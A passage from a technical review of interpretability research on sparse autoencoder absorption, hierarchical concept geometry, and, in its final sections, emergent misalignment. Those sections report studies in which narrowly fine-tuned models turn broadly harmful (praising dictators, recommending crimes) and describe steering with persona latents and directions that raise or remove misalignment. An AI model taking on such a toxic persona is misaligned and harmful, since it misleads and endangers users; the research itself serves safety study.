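Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, add no tree, order or gate. They blame absorption on penalties that look at one input at a time, and add one that looks at a whole batch. For each latent $i$ they find the latent $j$ whose decoder direction is most similar, and add

$$\rho_{ij}^2 \left( \lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2 \right)$$

to the loss, averaged over all latents. $Z_i$ is the list of latent $i$'s values across the batch, $\lVert Z_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between the two directions, with negative cosines set to zero.

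Take a batch of 100 inputs with 20 other dogs and 5 labradors:

| Quantity | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Total L1 | 30 | 27.1 |
| Sum of the two batch norms | 7.24 | 7.63 |
| Squared cosine between the directions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Added penalty | 0 | 3.8 |

The new penalty opposes the absorption that L1 favours. Most of the effect in this example comes from the cosine. The sum of norms alone would allow considerable partial absorption, since it keeps falling until the dog latent has lost a third of its value on labradors. Jin and colleagues derived the general condition under which the norms oppose further absorption and found that it held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked. At the median ratio of parent to child activity they report, the sum stops falling after a loss of about a tenth instead of a third.

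In tests on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and 60 to 120 active, C2R reduced absorption and splitting compared with BatchTopK and OrtSAE, an earlier design that penalises similar decoder directions. C2R did not harm reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption and splitting, but they were the only ones whose reconstructions reduced the language model's accuracy. C2R also worked on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. It adds little computation because training applies its penalty only at every fifth step.

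The penalty does not distinguish a redundant pair of latents from two real features whose directions happen to be similar, a risk that Jin and colleagues mention. The risk would be serious if the network itself represented child concepts in directions close to those of their parents.

### The structures compared

The designs impose quite different amounts of structure:

| Design | How the parent contributes | Tree | Parents per child |
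|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Directly, beside the child | None, only an order | Any number |
| H-SAE | Directly, and opens a gate for its children | Fixed shape, learned content | One |
| Tree SAE | Directly, and opens a gate for its children | Learned | At most one |
| Feature forest | As the sum of its children, in a separate SAE | Learned | At most one |
| Meta-SAE | Through the child's direction | Learned weights | Several |
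| Matching pursuit | Directly, before or after the child | None | Any number |
| C2R | Directly, beside the child | None | Any number |

A tree allows each concept only one parent, but some concepts belong under two. A forged medical record, for example, is both a deception and a medical document. If it is placed under medicine, a researcher who looks in the deception branch will not find it. H-SAEs and Tree SAEs can work around this by learning two copies of the concept, one under each parent, though this adds some redundancy.

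Because the settings differ between papers, only comparisons within a row of the next table are safe.

| Source | Activations | Latents | L0 | First-letter absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 40 | Matryoshka 0.05, BatchTopK 0.49 |
| Luo and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 16,384 | 50 | Forest 0.08, independent SAE 0.16 |
| Jin and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 60–120 | Matryoshka lowest, then C2R |
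| *Tree SAE* | GPT-2 small, layer 5 | About 24,000 | 32–80 | Tree and Matryoshka similar, TopK higher, matching pursuit highest |

Matryoshka SAEs score lowest, or about equal to the lowest, in all three comparisons that include them, each run by a different group. That makes them the best-supported choice for someone who wants general latents and can accept somewhat worse reconstruction. However, the evidence comes from spelling, and the designs may rank differently on other concepts.

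### Whether the hierarchy was there already

A dictionary can have low absorption without having recovered the network's own hierarchy. C2R lowers absorption without representing any hierarchy, as does using a small dictionary. A gate makes the parent latent fire whenever the child latent does, even if the two were paired at random.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, made the most direct attempt to separate the two. They trained six kinds of SAE, each with 64 active latents, on image activations from the vision models CLIP and DINOv2 and the multimodal model Gemma-4 E2B. The H-SAE comes with a tree, so they built links only for the others, connecting one latent to another if the first was active at least 90% of the time the second was, weighted by activation strength. They then checked whether the linked latents made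 sense as general and specific concepts, counting a latent as more specific if the images that activated it were more alike.

Even an ordinary TopK SAE did fairly well. On CLIP, about a third of its latents belonged to the resulting hierarchy, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. Its training did not encourage a hierarchy, so these results are better evidence that the activations contain one than any result from a gated design.

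The H-SAE's children were almost never more specific than their parents, whereas random pairs would pass that test half the time. A child can fire only on its parent's images, so this means the images that activated the child most strongly were more varied than those that activated the parent most strongly. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the imposed tree had no semantic meaning. The convincing examples from Muchane and colleagues, such as marriage and divorce, came from a language model and a much larger dictionary, so the tree may work better there. But a few good examples don't show how good a typical branch is, and the image study measured every branch.

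Matching pursuit produced no links on CLIP. Of the study's two Matryoshka designs, the one with nested dictionary sizes, which follows Bussmann and colleagues, learned mostly broad latents whose children were no more specific than expected by chance. The other nests sparsity levels, so the SAE must reconstruct each activation with 64 active latents, with 128, and so on. It linked more than half of its latents and was the only design whose hierarchies went well beyond two levels. In one hierarchy, a latent for birds led to one for chickens, which led to roosters, hens and eggs. Another grouped swimming pools with billiard tables, which makes no sense as a category of objects but is a real link in the model, presumably because CLIP learned from captions and both are called "pool".

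The study also found what it calls soft absorption, in which the parent still fires but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. This resembles partial absorption, and most designs that reduced complete absorption still had it. But the measure assumes that a parent's strength should rise with its child's. If the two vary freely in the network, as Peng and colleagues assume, a weak correlation between them correctly reflects the network.

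The same experiment allows a fair comparison of how much reconstruction accuracy each design loses, because the designs have the same sparsity and dictionary size. The table shows the share of variance each design left unexplained.

| Design | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.0% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 10.7% | 22.2% | 21.5% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 11.2% | 23.2% | 20.5% |
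| H-SAE | 11.5% | 26.5% | 21.7% |
| Matching pursuit | 6.1% | 14.2% | 14.5% |

The design with the best reconstruction produced almost no hierarchy. Adding structure reduced performance slightly on CLIP and more on the other two models. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents could be more useful than a sparser one without them.

Their random reference values give the score expected if the latents were unrelated, but they do not test whether a particular tree matters. Luo and colleagues used a different baseline, in which they trained SAEs independently and linked them after training. The forest's parents and children fired together more consistently than the baseline's, as expected, because the loss trains them to match. More persuasively, a language model that saw only example texts judged that more of the forest's links than the baseline's connected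 a general concept to a specific one.

A shuffled tree would be a stronger control. Researchers could train a Tree SAE as usual, randomly reassign its children among parents that fire equally often, and train a second SAE from scratch with that shuffled tree held fixed. If absorption fell just as far, the original tree would not be the reason. The Tree SAE and the Matryoshka SAE share a loss and had similar absorption on GPT-2, so most of the benefit may come from the loss. If the original tree gave better reconstruction than the shuffled one with the same number of active latents, that would be evidence that its branches reflect structure in the network.

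## The geometry of parent and child concepts inside models

If a network represents concepts as a bifactor model does, its vector for "labrador" should be its vector for "dog" plus a second vector unrelated to it. Researchers can look for this pattern in the network's vectors without training an SAE. Several studies have found the pattern, but some of it follows from how the studies calculate the vectors, and simple word statistics can produce much of the rest.

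### A vector for each category of words

A language model's last step is to score every token in its vocabulary. Each token has a fixed unembedding vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue that adding the vector for a general concept, such as "dog", to the final activation should make dog words more likely without changing the odds between "labrador" and "poodle". A vector that changed those odds would represent a mixture of "dog" and a particular breed.

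From this requirement they prove that the difference between a child's vector and its parent's is perpendicular to the parent's:

$$(\ell_{\text{child}} - \ell_{\text{parent}}) \cdot \ell_{\text{parent}} = 0$$

Suppose "dog" is (2, 0) and "labrador" is (2, 1). The difference is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to (2, 0). If "labrador" were (3, 1), the difference would be (1, 1) and its dot product with the dog vector would be 2, so adding the dog vector would favour labradors over other dogs.

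The proof assumes that such vectors exist. To find out whether they do, Park and colleagues estimated them in Gemma-2B for 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They first whitened the unembedding vectors, which means shifting and stretching the whole set until it has a mean of zero, the same variance in every direction and no correlations between directions. For each category they then calculated the average $m$ of its words' whitened vectors and the covariance $C$ of those vectors, and set

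$$u = \frac{C^{\dagger} m}{\lVert C^{\dagger} m \rVert}, \qquad \ell = (u \cdot m)\,u$$

The pseudo-inverse $C^{\dagger}$ gives less weight to directions in which the category's words differ from one another. The factor $u \cdot m$ sets the vector's length to the words' average projection onto $u$.

Whitening connects this geometry to factor analysis. After whitening, the dot product of two directions equals the covariance between words' scores on them across the vocabulary. Perpendicular directions therefore give uncorrelated scores, as a bifactor model requires. Without whitening, the cosines between parents and differences were not close to zero.

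Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70% of the category's words and tested it on the other 30%. On average, the held-out words projected to about the full length of the vector, and random words projected to about zero. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also projected to about zero. This is good evidence that a single direction can identify members of a category, including words not used to estimate it. As predicted, the parent vector was nearly perpendicular to the difference between the child and parent vectors, with a cosine near zero. The cosine was far from zero when a randomly chosen parent replaced the real one.

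### What nested word lists guarantee

Perpendicularity adds less to these results than it seems to, because it follows whenever each of two nested word lists has a direction that identifies it perfectly. Suppose 25% of the words in a vocabulary name dogs, 5% name labradors, and both lists have such directions. With lengths set as above, subtracting the dog vector from the labrador vector gives a score of 16 to labrador words, −4 to other dog words and 0 to everything else. These are 20 times the scores of 0.8, −0.2 and 0 in the earlier factor-model example, so they are also uncorrelated with "dog". The difference between child and parent vectors is uncorrelated with the parent in this way for any two nested lists with perfect directions.

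Even an arbitrary list of tokens can produce perpendicular parent and child directions. The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* gives an example with six tokens, a to f, in a six-dimensional space, where whitening can make all six vectors perpendicular. If a, b and c are labelled "bleggs", the average blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), and subtracting it from a leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of these two vectors is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0.

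Gemma-2B has 256,000 token vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all of them perpendicular, but random directions in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The post reports similar plots for categories made of random words, and for animal categories in a model with random unembedding vectors. Words for joy also scored about zero on the "sadness" axis, although one would expect opposites to score below zero.

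Park and colleagues ran a control that answers part of this objection. When they shuffled the vectors among the words and used the complete lists, the cosines stayed near zero, which confirms that nested lists alone can produce this result. They then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosines from the shuffled vectors fell to about −0.2, while those from the real vectors stayed near zero.

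The cosine of −0.2 is roughly what unrelated word vectors should give. If each category vector is a simple average, the expected cosine is −0.16 when the child has a quarter of the parent's words and −0.24 when it has half. Real categories do better because their words share something, so different samples of those words have similar averages. This supports the claim that Gemma-2B has a direction for each of many categories, and that the children of a category contain its direction to a similar degree.

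### The same pattern across 44 models

Park and colleagues' whitening method works only at a model's final step. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked at every layer of 25 vision models and 19 language models. They represented each concept by the average of its members' whitened activations and took the parent, child and sibling relations from WordNet.

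The average cosine between the vectors for a child concept and its parent was 0.72. The child's vector minus the parent's had an average cosine of 0.00 with the parent's, and these differences had a cosine of −0.30 between two siblings. With a random unrelated concept in place of the parent, the three values were 0.00, −0.71 and 0.73.

Averaging alone could produce the zero. If the parent's vector $m$ is the average of its children's vectors $v_i$, weighted by their shares $p_i$ of its members, then

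$$\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - m)\cdot m = m \cdot m - m \cdot m = 0$$

whatever the network has learned. Single children can still have large positive or negative values that cancel. Averaging also pushes siblings apart, since their differences from their own average must sum to zero. With four children of equal length and cosines of 0.4 between them, the three values would be 0.74, 0 and −0.33, close to the measured ones.

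If the average for a parent such as "mammal" includes the examples used for "dog" and "cat", that overlap could affect the measured relationship between parent and child. The random-concept control can't rule this out, because an unrelated concept would not include the child's examples. Using separate samples for parent and child, as Park and colleagues do, would be a better control.

The control does contain evidence of a shared component, because a value of 0.73 implies a cosine of about 0.46 between siblings when the vectors have equal length and are perpendicular to the random concept. Averaging does not guarantee this similarity, so it comes from the models. Shang and colleagues also found that differences between concepts were similar across models. After a rotation to align two language models, the difference between two concepts in one had an average cosine of 0.91 with the same difference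 in the other. The average was 0.49 between a vision model and a language model.

Parent and child vectors share a component, but their positions don't determine which dictionary would describe the network best. Park and colleagues' vector for "labrador" includes the dog direction, just as the labrador latent does in an absorbing dictionary. They suggest that SAEs may struggle to separate "animal", "mammal" and "bird" because these vectors point in similar directions, and that a parent vector plus the children's differences from it would separate cleanly. But either set of vectors can describe the same activations. Choosing between them resembles choosing between Thurstone's correlated factors and Holzinger's uncorrelated ones.

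### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain the shared component without assuming that a network has any special way to represent hierarchies. They start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet's tree appear near each other in text more often. "Bird" and "animal" are one step apart, and "bird" and "fish" are two. A measure of co-occurrence, adjusted for how common each word is, falls roughly exponentially with this distance $d$:

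$$f(d) = \alpha e^{-\beta d}$$

Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one vector, learns from how often words occur together. In the idealised case, the dot product of two word vectors equals a measure of the words' co-occurrence. Nava and Wyart prove that in this case, if the words form a regular tree, the vectors' main directions of variation follow the hierarchy from coarse to fine. The first direction gives all the words the same sign. The next separates the largest branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They also found this order in word2vec vectors and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B.

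Their formula also shows how much the choice of parent vector matters. For a small tree of organisms, they fitted $\alpha = 1.967$ and $\beta = 1.235$, which gives dot products of 1.97 for a word's vector with itself, 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", and 0.17 for "bird" and "fish". The parent could be the vector for the word "animal", or the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish". The first two rows of the table are measurements by Shang and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from the fitted formula.

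| Parent vector | Child and parent | Difference and parent | Siblings' differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real parent, 44 models | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Random concept, 44 models | 0.00 | −0.71 | 0.73 |
| Average of the three words | 0.66 | −0.04 | −0.62 |
| The word "animal" | 0.29 | −0.60 | 0.35 |

Both calculated rows have the same co-occurrences, but only the average gives a difference almost perpendicular to the parent. A researcher who used the vector for the word "animal" instead would conclude that the hierarchy was not orthogonal.

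Nava and Wyart accept that the geometry is real but argue that it doesn't need a mechanism specific to hierarchies. The statistics they use to explain it could also give a network a useful general direction, so their explanation isn't evidence that the network doesn't use one. The explanation is also incomplete, because the same pattern appears in a vision model trained without text, by reconstructing images. Averaging or similarities between the images could explain the pattern there.

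### Counter-evidence from mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to test these claims because its hierarchies are exact. For example, every field is a ring by definition. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (Gangloff, 2026) used a language model to write up to 90 short texts about each of 201 mathematical concepts. The vector for a concept was the average activation at the last token of its texts, minus the average over all concepts.

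Gangloff also applied Park and colleagues' estimator to 32 mathematical structures in two reasoning models. The cosine between the parent and the difference was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 for unrelated concepts. For two vectors of equal length with a cosine of $\rho$ between them, the value is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is −0.71 when they are perpendicular. The estimator therefore made a concept and its parent look almost unrelated.

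Differences in sampling probably explain much of the disagreement with Park and colleagues. Their word list for "animal" contains the list for "mammal", so the two vectors share data and its noise. The mathematical study uses separate texts for each concept. For unrelated data, the expected cosine is 0 when the parent's sample contains the child's, about −0.2 with separate 70% samples, and −0.71 when two samples of equal size do not overlap. Whitening makes this worse by giving noisy directions as much weight as informative ones. The last token of a text is also a noisier example than a single word, because a text contains much besides its main concept.

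Without whitening, parents and children looked much more alike. Gangloff measured how highly a child's texts scored on the parent's vector, divided by the score of the parent's own texts. A ratio of 1 means that the difference is perpendicular to the parent. The ratio depended heavily on what the vectors subtracted, as these results for a model with 7 billion parameters show:

| Average subtracted | Ratio for the direct parent | Ratio for an unrelated structure |
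|---|---|---|
| Non-mathematical texts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| General mathematical texts | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Texts about all the concepts | 0.76 | −0.03 |

In the first row, unrelated structures score almost as high as parents, so the high scores are weak evidence for perpendicularity. The scores are close because all the vectors in that row share a large component for mathematics in general. Subtracting the average over all concepts removes this component, and parents then score clearly higher than unrelated structures.

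But parents may stand out only because they are close to their children. Gangloff compared ancestors with unrelated structures the same number of steps away, always at least three. Across four models, the ancestor had the higher ratio in 49% to 55% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. In a second test, a child's texts should score higher on an ancestor than the ancestor's texts do on the child. They did in 54% to 59% of pairs. Every confidence interval included 50%, but the intervals were wide enough to hide a modest effect. For one model, the interval for the first test ran from 43% to 66%.

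The same tests on word counts gave 50% and 47%, and word counts matched the distances between concepts as closely as the activations did. This fits Nava and Wyart's explanation that co-occurrence depends on distance, which is the same from "bird" to "animal" as from "animal" to "bird". Averages over texts may therefore show that two concepts are related but not which is the parent.

The models encoded whether a concept applied to a structure. Gangloff trained a probe on statements of the form "x is a c" and tested it on structures absent from its training. The hard cases were near misses, such as calling the symmetric group $S_3$ abelian, when it is a group but not an abelian one. The probe separated near misses from true statements with an AUC of about 0.85 in the smaller reasoning model and 0.98 in the larger one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe on word counts scored 0.20.

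Another kind of average also captured membership. It was computed from questions such as "Is x a c?", at the token that names the object, by subtracting the average for objects outside the category. The first vectors therefore failed because of the method used to compute them. The distinction between membership and related topic matters for a monitor, because a news report about fraud is close to deception in topic even if the report is honest.

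### From structure to use

Even a clear geometric pattern doesn't show that a network uses it. Park and colleagues tested the effect of adding the difference between "animal" and "plant" to the final activation. Scores for animal words rose by 5.1 on average relative to plant words, while scores for reptile words relative to mammal words changed by an average of only −0.06. But the standard deviation across pairs of mammal and reptile words was 1.2, enough to change the odds between two words by a factor of about three. These changes can be calculated from the unembedding vectors used in the estimate, whatever the input text. They show what the last step would do with such an activation, but not whether earlier layers produce or rely on it.

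In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested earlier layers of four models. Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, starts with a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of" and approximates the model's computation between two layers with a linear map. The map takes the activation for "Tokyo" at the earlier layer to the activation for "Japan" at the later layer. An approximate inverse then takes "Japan" back to the earlier layer, where it gives a direction for "part of Japan". The researchers fitted these maps on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others, for example on Asia and Africa after fitting on the other continents.

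Across the models and five domains tested, the best-matching direction identified the correct parent in 53% to 98% of cases. Shuffling the parents' labels reduced accuracy to below 2%. To test whether the models use these directions, Sakata and colleagues subtracted one parent's direction and added another's, for example replacing "part of France" with "part of Germany" in the activation for "Paris". In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the new parent more likely than the old one in 56% of cases, averaged over the domains. Random changes of the same size did so in 0.14% of cases.

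Directions that identified parents accurately did not always affect the model's behaviour. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified 80% of the parents, but replacing those directions changed the answer in only 12% of cases. The model may rely on other directions, or on several at once.

These interventions give better evidence than cosine similarities that the model uses these directions, but they don't test the bifactor structure itself. Changing only the direct parent sometimes also changed the model's predictions about higher ancestors, just as moving Paris to a country in Asia would change its continent. A higher-order model predicts this because the ancestor acts through the parent. A bifactor model can also explain it if the country's vector contains the continent's direction, because the edit then replaces both. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have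 to separately change the shared direction and what each child adds to it. If the addition for "labrador" is independent of "dog" in the model's computation, replacing it with the addition for "poodle" should change the predicted breed without changing any prediction about dogs in general.

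## General misalignment and character traits in activations

A model's own traits, such as a tendency to give harmful answers, may have general and narrower forms, as do concepts in the text it processes, such as "dog" and "labrador". The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts giving many other kinds.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the requests presented the same code as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports also causes the effect. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona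 Subspace* that the measured rate depends on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48. Most studies use a language model to judge answers, and count an answer as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

One possible explanation is a bifactor model, in which harm in each domain combines a general factor with a specific one. Training on bad medical advice could raise both, and the increase in the general factor would affect other domains. If so, models fine-tuned on different harms should all change along a shared direction, and each should also change in a way specific to the harm it was trained on.

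Researchers usually compute such a direction by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. But an average exists even if the cases have nothing in common. If four kinds of harm had perpendicular directions of equal length, the average of those directions would have a cosine of 0.5 with each, and steering with it would push a model towards all four harms. Researchers who average over many kinds of harm are therefore assuming a general factor, and to test for one they need a separate direction for each kind.

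### Directions from different harms

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared separate directions and reported cosines mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, suspected that this agreement depends on the format of the training data. They added models fine-tuned on insecure code and on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and rewrote some of the conversational datasets as code without changing the content.

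| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

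A single general factor cannot produce the three Olmo values. If each direction were the sum of a general part and a part unique to that direction, the cosines would be products of general loadings, like the correlations in Spearman's model. Since no loading can exceed 1, the cosine between medical advice and code would have to be at least 0.77 × 0.18, or about 0.14, but it never exceeded 0.02 at any layer. The values look more like the result of a group factor for advice. A researcher who studied only advice datasets would mistake that factor for a general one.

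However, the directions also reflect the format of the data. The direction for medical advice has a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the direction for the same advice rewritten, so part of the difference between the advice and code directions may come from format rather than harm.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a misalignment direction transfers between fine-tuned models. An Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. Removing a general misalignment direction should have lowered the rate. The test covers only one pair of models and the starting rate was low, so it is better evidence that transfer can fail than that it usually does.

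### Misalignment as ordinary generalisation

Li and colleagues also argue that the spread of misalignment is ordinary generalisation, because a fine-tuned model behaves worst on the prompts most like its training data. For each of 822 prompts from real conversations, they measured how far the original model's activation was from its average activation on the training prompts. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The analysis averages the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker.

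Telling a model to act evil did not produce this pattern consistently. On a different set of prompts, the correlation averaged −0.08 for four models with an evil system prompt and −0.75 for the same models fine-tuned on insecure code. Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch a model to an evil persona.

That conclusion seems right, but it doesn't rule out a general factor. Items can load differently on a general factor, and prompts near the training data may have higher loadings. The distances measure where misalignment appears, so they don't test for a shared direction or assume one.

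*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found similar unevenness. A model's activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful its answers were after fine-tuning. The rest depended partly on the training data, because different datasets made the same model misbehave on different questions.

### A shared core before fine-tuning

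Nadaf looked for a general component before any harmful training, in Qwen2.5 14B. The model read the same response twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as careful. The words were identical, so the difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four domains, including code, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference and measured how much the domains overlapped:

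$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between matched directions in the two domains. The average overlap was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions, and it varied little between pairs of domains. Roughly half of each domain's structure was shared and half was its own.

This tests for a general factor because each domain had its own directions. Code shared as much as the other domains did, unlike in Li and colleagues' comparison. One possible reason is that Nadaf kept the text fixed, which removes differences in format. Another is that every domain used the same contrast between a reckless and a careful speaker, which would create some overlap by itself. A contrast between writing styles overlapped even more across domains (0.80), although about 82% of the persona core lay outside the style core.

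Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%, and nearly all answers remained coherent.

The share of answers that followed the bad training data in its own domain fell from 90% to zero, although removing only a general factor should have left this narrow habit in place. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to act as any kind of bad adviser. When Nadaf instead removed the directions from a model that was already misaligned, only about 36% of the misalignment went away. The rest may depend on other mechanisms, or the later intervention may be weaker.

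Pruning gives a result closer to the bifactor prediction. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes deleting weights identified from one harmful domain before fine-tuning on another. This reduced emergent misalignment, and the deleted weights were largely separable from those behind the narrow behaviour. Because the weights came from one domain and the fine-tuning data from another, the experiment tests generality rather than averaging across domains.

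### The test for a shared circuit

Similar directions could still arise from different computations. In October 2026, Haseeb and Tahir tested this in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, using three versions of Qwen2.5 3B fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of answers. They then copied the outputs of attention heads, which move information between tokens, into the original model one at a time and measured how far each one moved the activation along that direction.

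Three heads were among the top five in all three versions. Three random sets of five from the 368 candidates would share even one head less than once in a thousand tries. Replacing each version's top five with the original model's outputs reduced misalignment:

| Fine-tuned on | Unmodified | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
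| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Haseeb and Tahir also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between versions and measured how much this restored the heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers. The medical version's outputs restored 59% of the effect in the financial version, and the other five swaps restored between 83% and 119%. The heads therefore function similarly, but not identically, in all three versions.

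The experiment assumes that each version has a single direction, but it does test what the versions share. The final tests used only nine prompts, and all the answer pairs came from the medical version, which may make the three versions look more alike than they are. None of the versions was trained on code, so the heads could belong to a factor for bad advice. The obvious next step is to repeat the test on a model trained on insecure code.

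### Lost training or a learned persona

A shared component might reflect the loss of earlier alignment training. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, suggests that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes this training. In one example, the fine-tuned model and the base model, which had not been aligned, assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the aligned model assigned it a much lower probability. Giordani also reports a direction that both insecure code and other harmful answers activate, though two kinds of harm are a limited test of generality.

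Erosion probably explains only part of the effect. Zhang and colleagues compared scores question by question and found an average correlation of about 0.3 between base models and misaligned ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned after fine-tuning as the ordinary version. The version without safety training had still learned to follow instructions, so some erosion remains possible.

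Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned various characters, including bad ones, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful answers strengthens a bad character because that character makes those answers more likely, and the model then shows the character's other habits too.

### Misaligned-persona latents

The evidence for this comes from an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues ranked the latents by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning, averaged over nine misaligned models. They steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

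The strongest latent, "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona without rules. Its average activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. That average also rose noticeably when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the models still scored zero for misalignment.

The ranking favours general latents, because an increase in only one of the nine models counts a ninth as much as the same increase in all nine. Averaging therefore builds the assumption of a general factor into the ranking. But Wang and colleagues found that they could identify the most relevant latents with a single misaligned model, and they then examined the models separately.

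Several latents contribute to the effect in different ways. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce errors. Training on obviously wrong answers activated two sarcasm latents, and training on subtly wrong answers activated a latent for understatement. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by steering with any single latent. This looks like a broad factor alongside narrower ones, although the broad factor does not affect every kind of misbehaviour.

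Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. They compared models fine-tuned on bad answers in medicine, law and security with models fine-tuned on good ones. For steering, they chose about 30 latents per model, giving priority to those whose activation rose in several domains, which again favours general latents. About a fifth of the chosen latents caused misalignment, while random latents from the same lists almost never did.

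In Gemma 3 27B, one latent for harmful jailbreak personas raised misalignment to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. Gemma 2 9B had three strong latents, and each caused a different form of misalignment on the same question. One produced demands for worship, another produced rigid moral rules about gender, and the third produced calls for mass mobilisation.

Latents that cause misalignment when added do not always remove it when subtracted. Subtracting the worship latent from Gemma 2 cut misalignment to about 1% in every domain, but subtracting the latents that most strongly caused misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 7B did not remove it across domains. If one latent represented a general factor that drove all misalignment, adding it should have caused misalignment and subtracting it should have removed it.

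Neither study measured whether a persona latent fires on every kind of misaligned answer. An average over 44 prompts can rise because the latent fires strongly on a few of them, so the latent may identify a misaligned model and still miss many misaligned answers. Suppressing misalignment by subtracting the latent's direction doesn't show that the latent fires on every kind either, because the subtraction changes the activation even where the latent was inactive. The per-child recall test for absorption would be easy to apply, with domains of harm as the children.

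### Persona vectors

Researchers can find a trait in a model's activations without an SAE. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, the vector for a trait is the difference between a model's activations under two opposite system prompts, such as instructions to be evil and instructions to be kind. Other vectors represent sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. Researchers can use these vectors to monitor or steer a trait, and Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along them.

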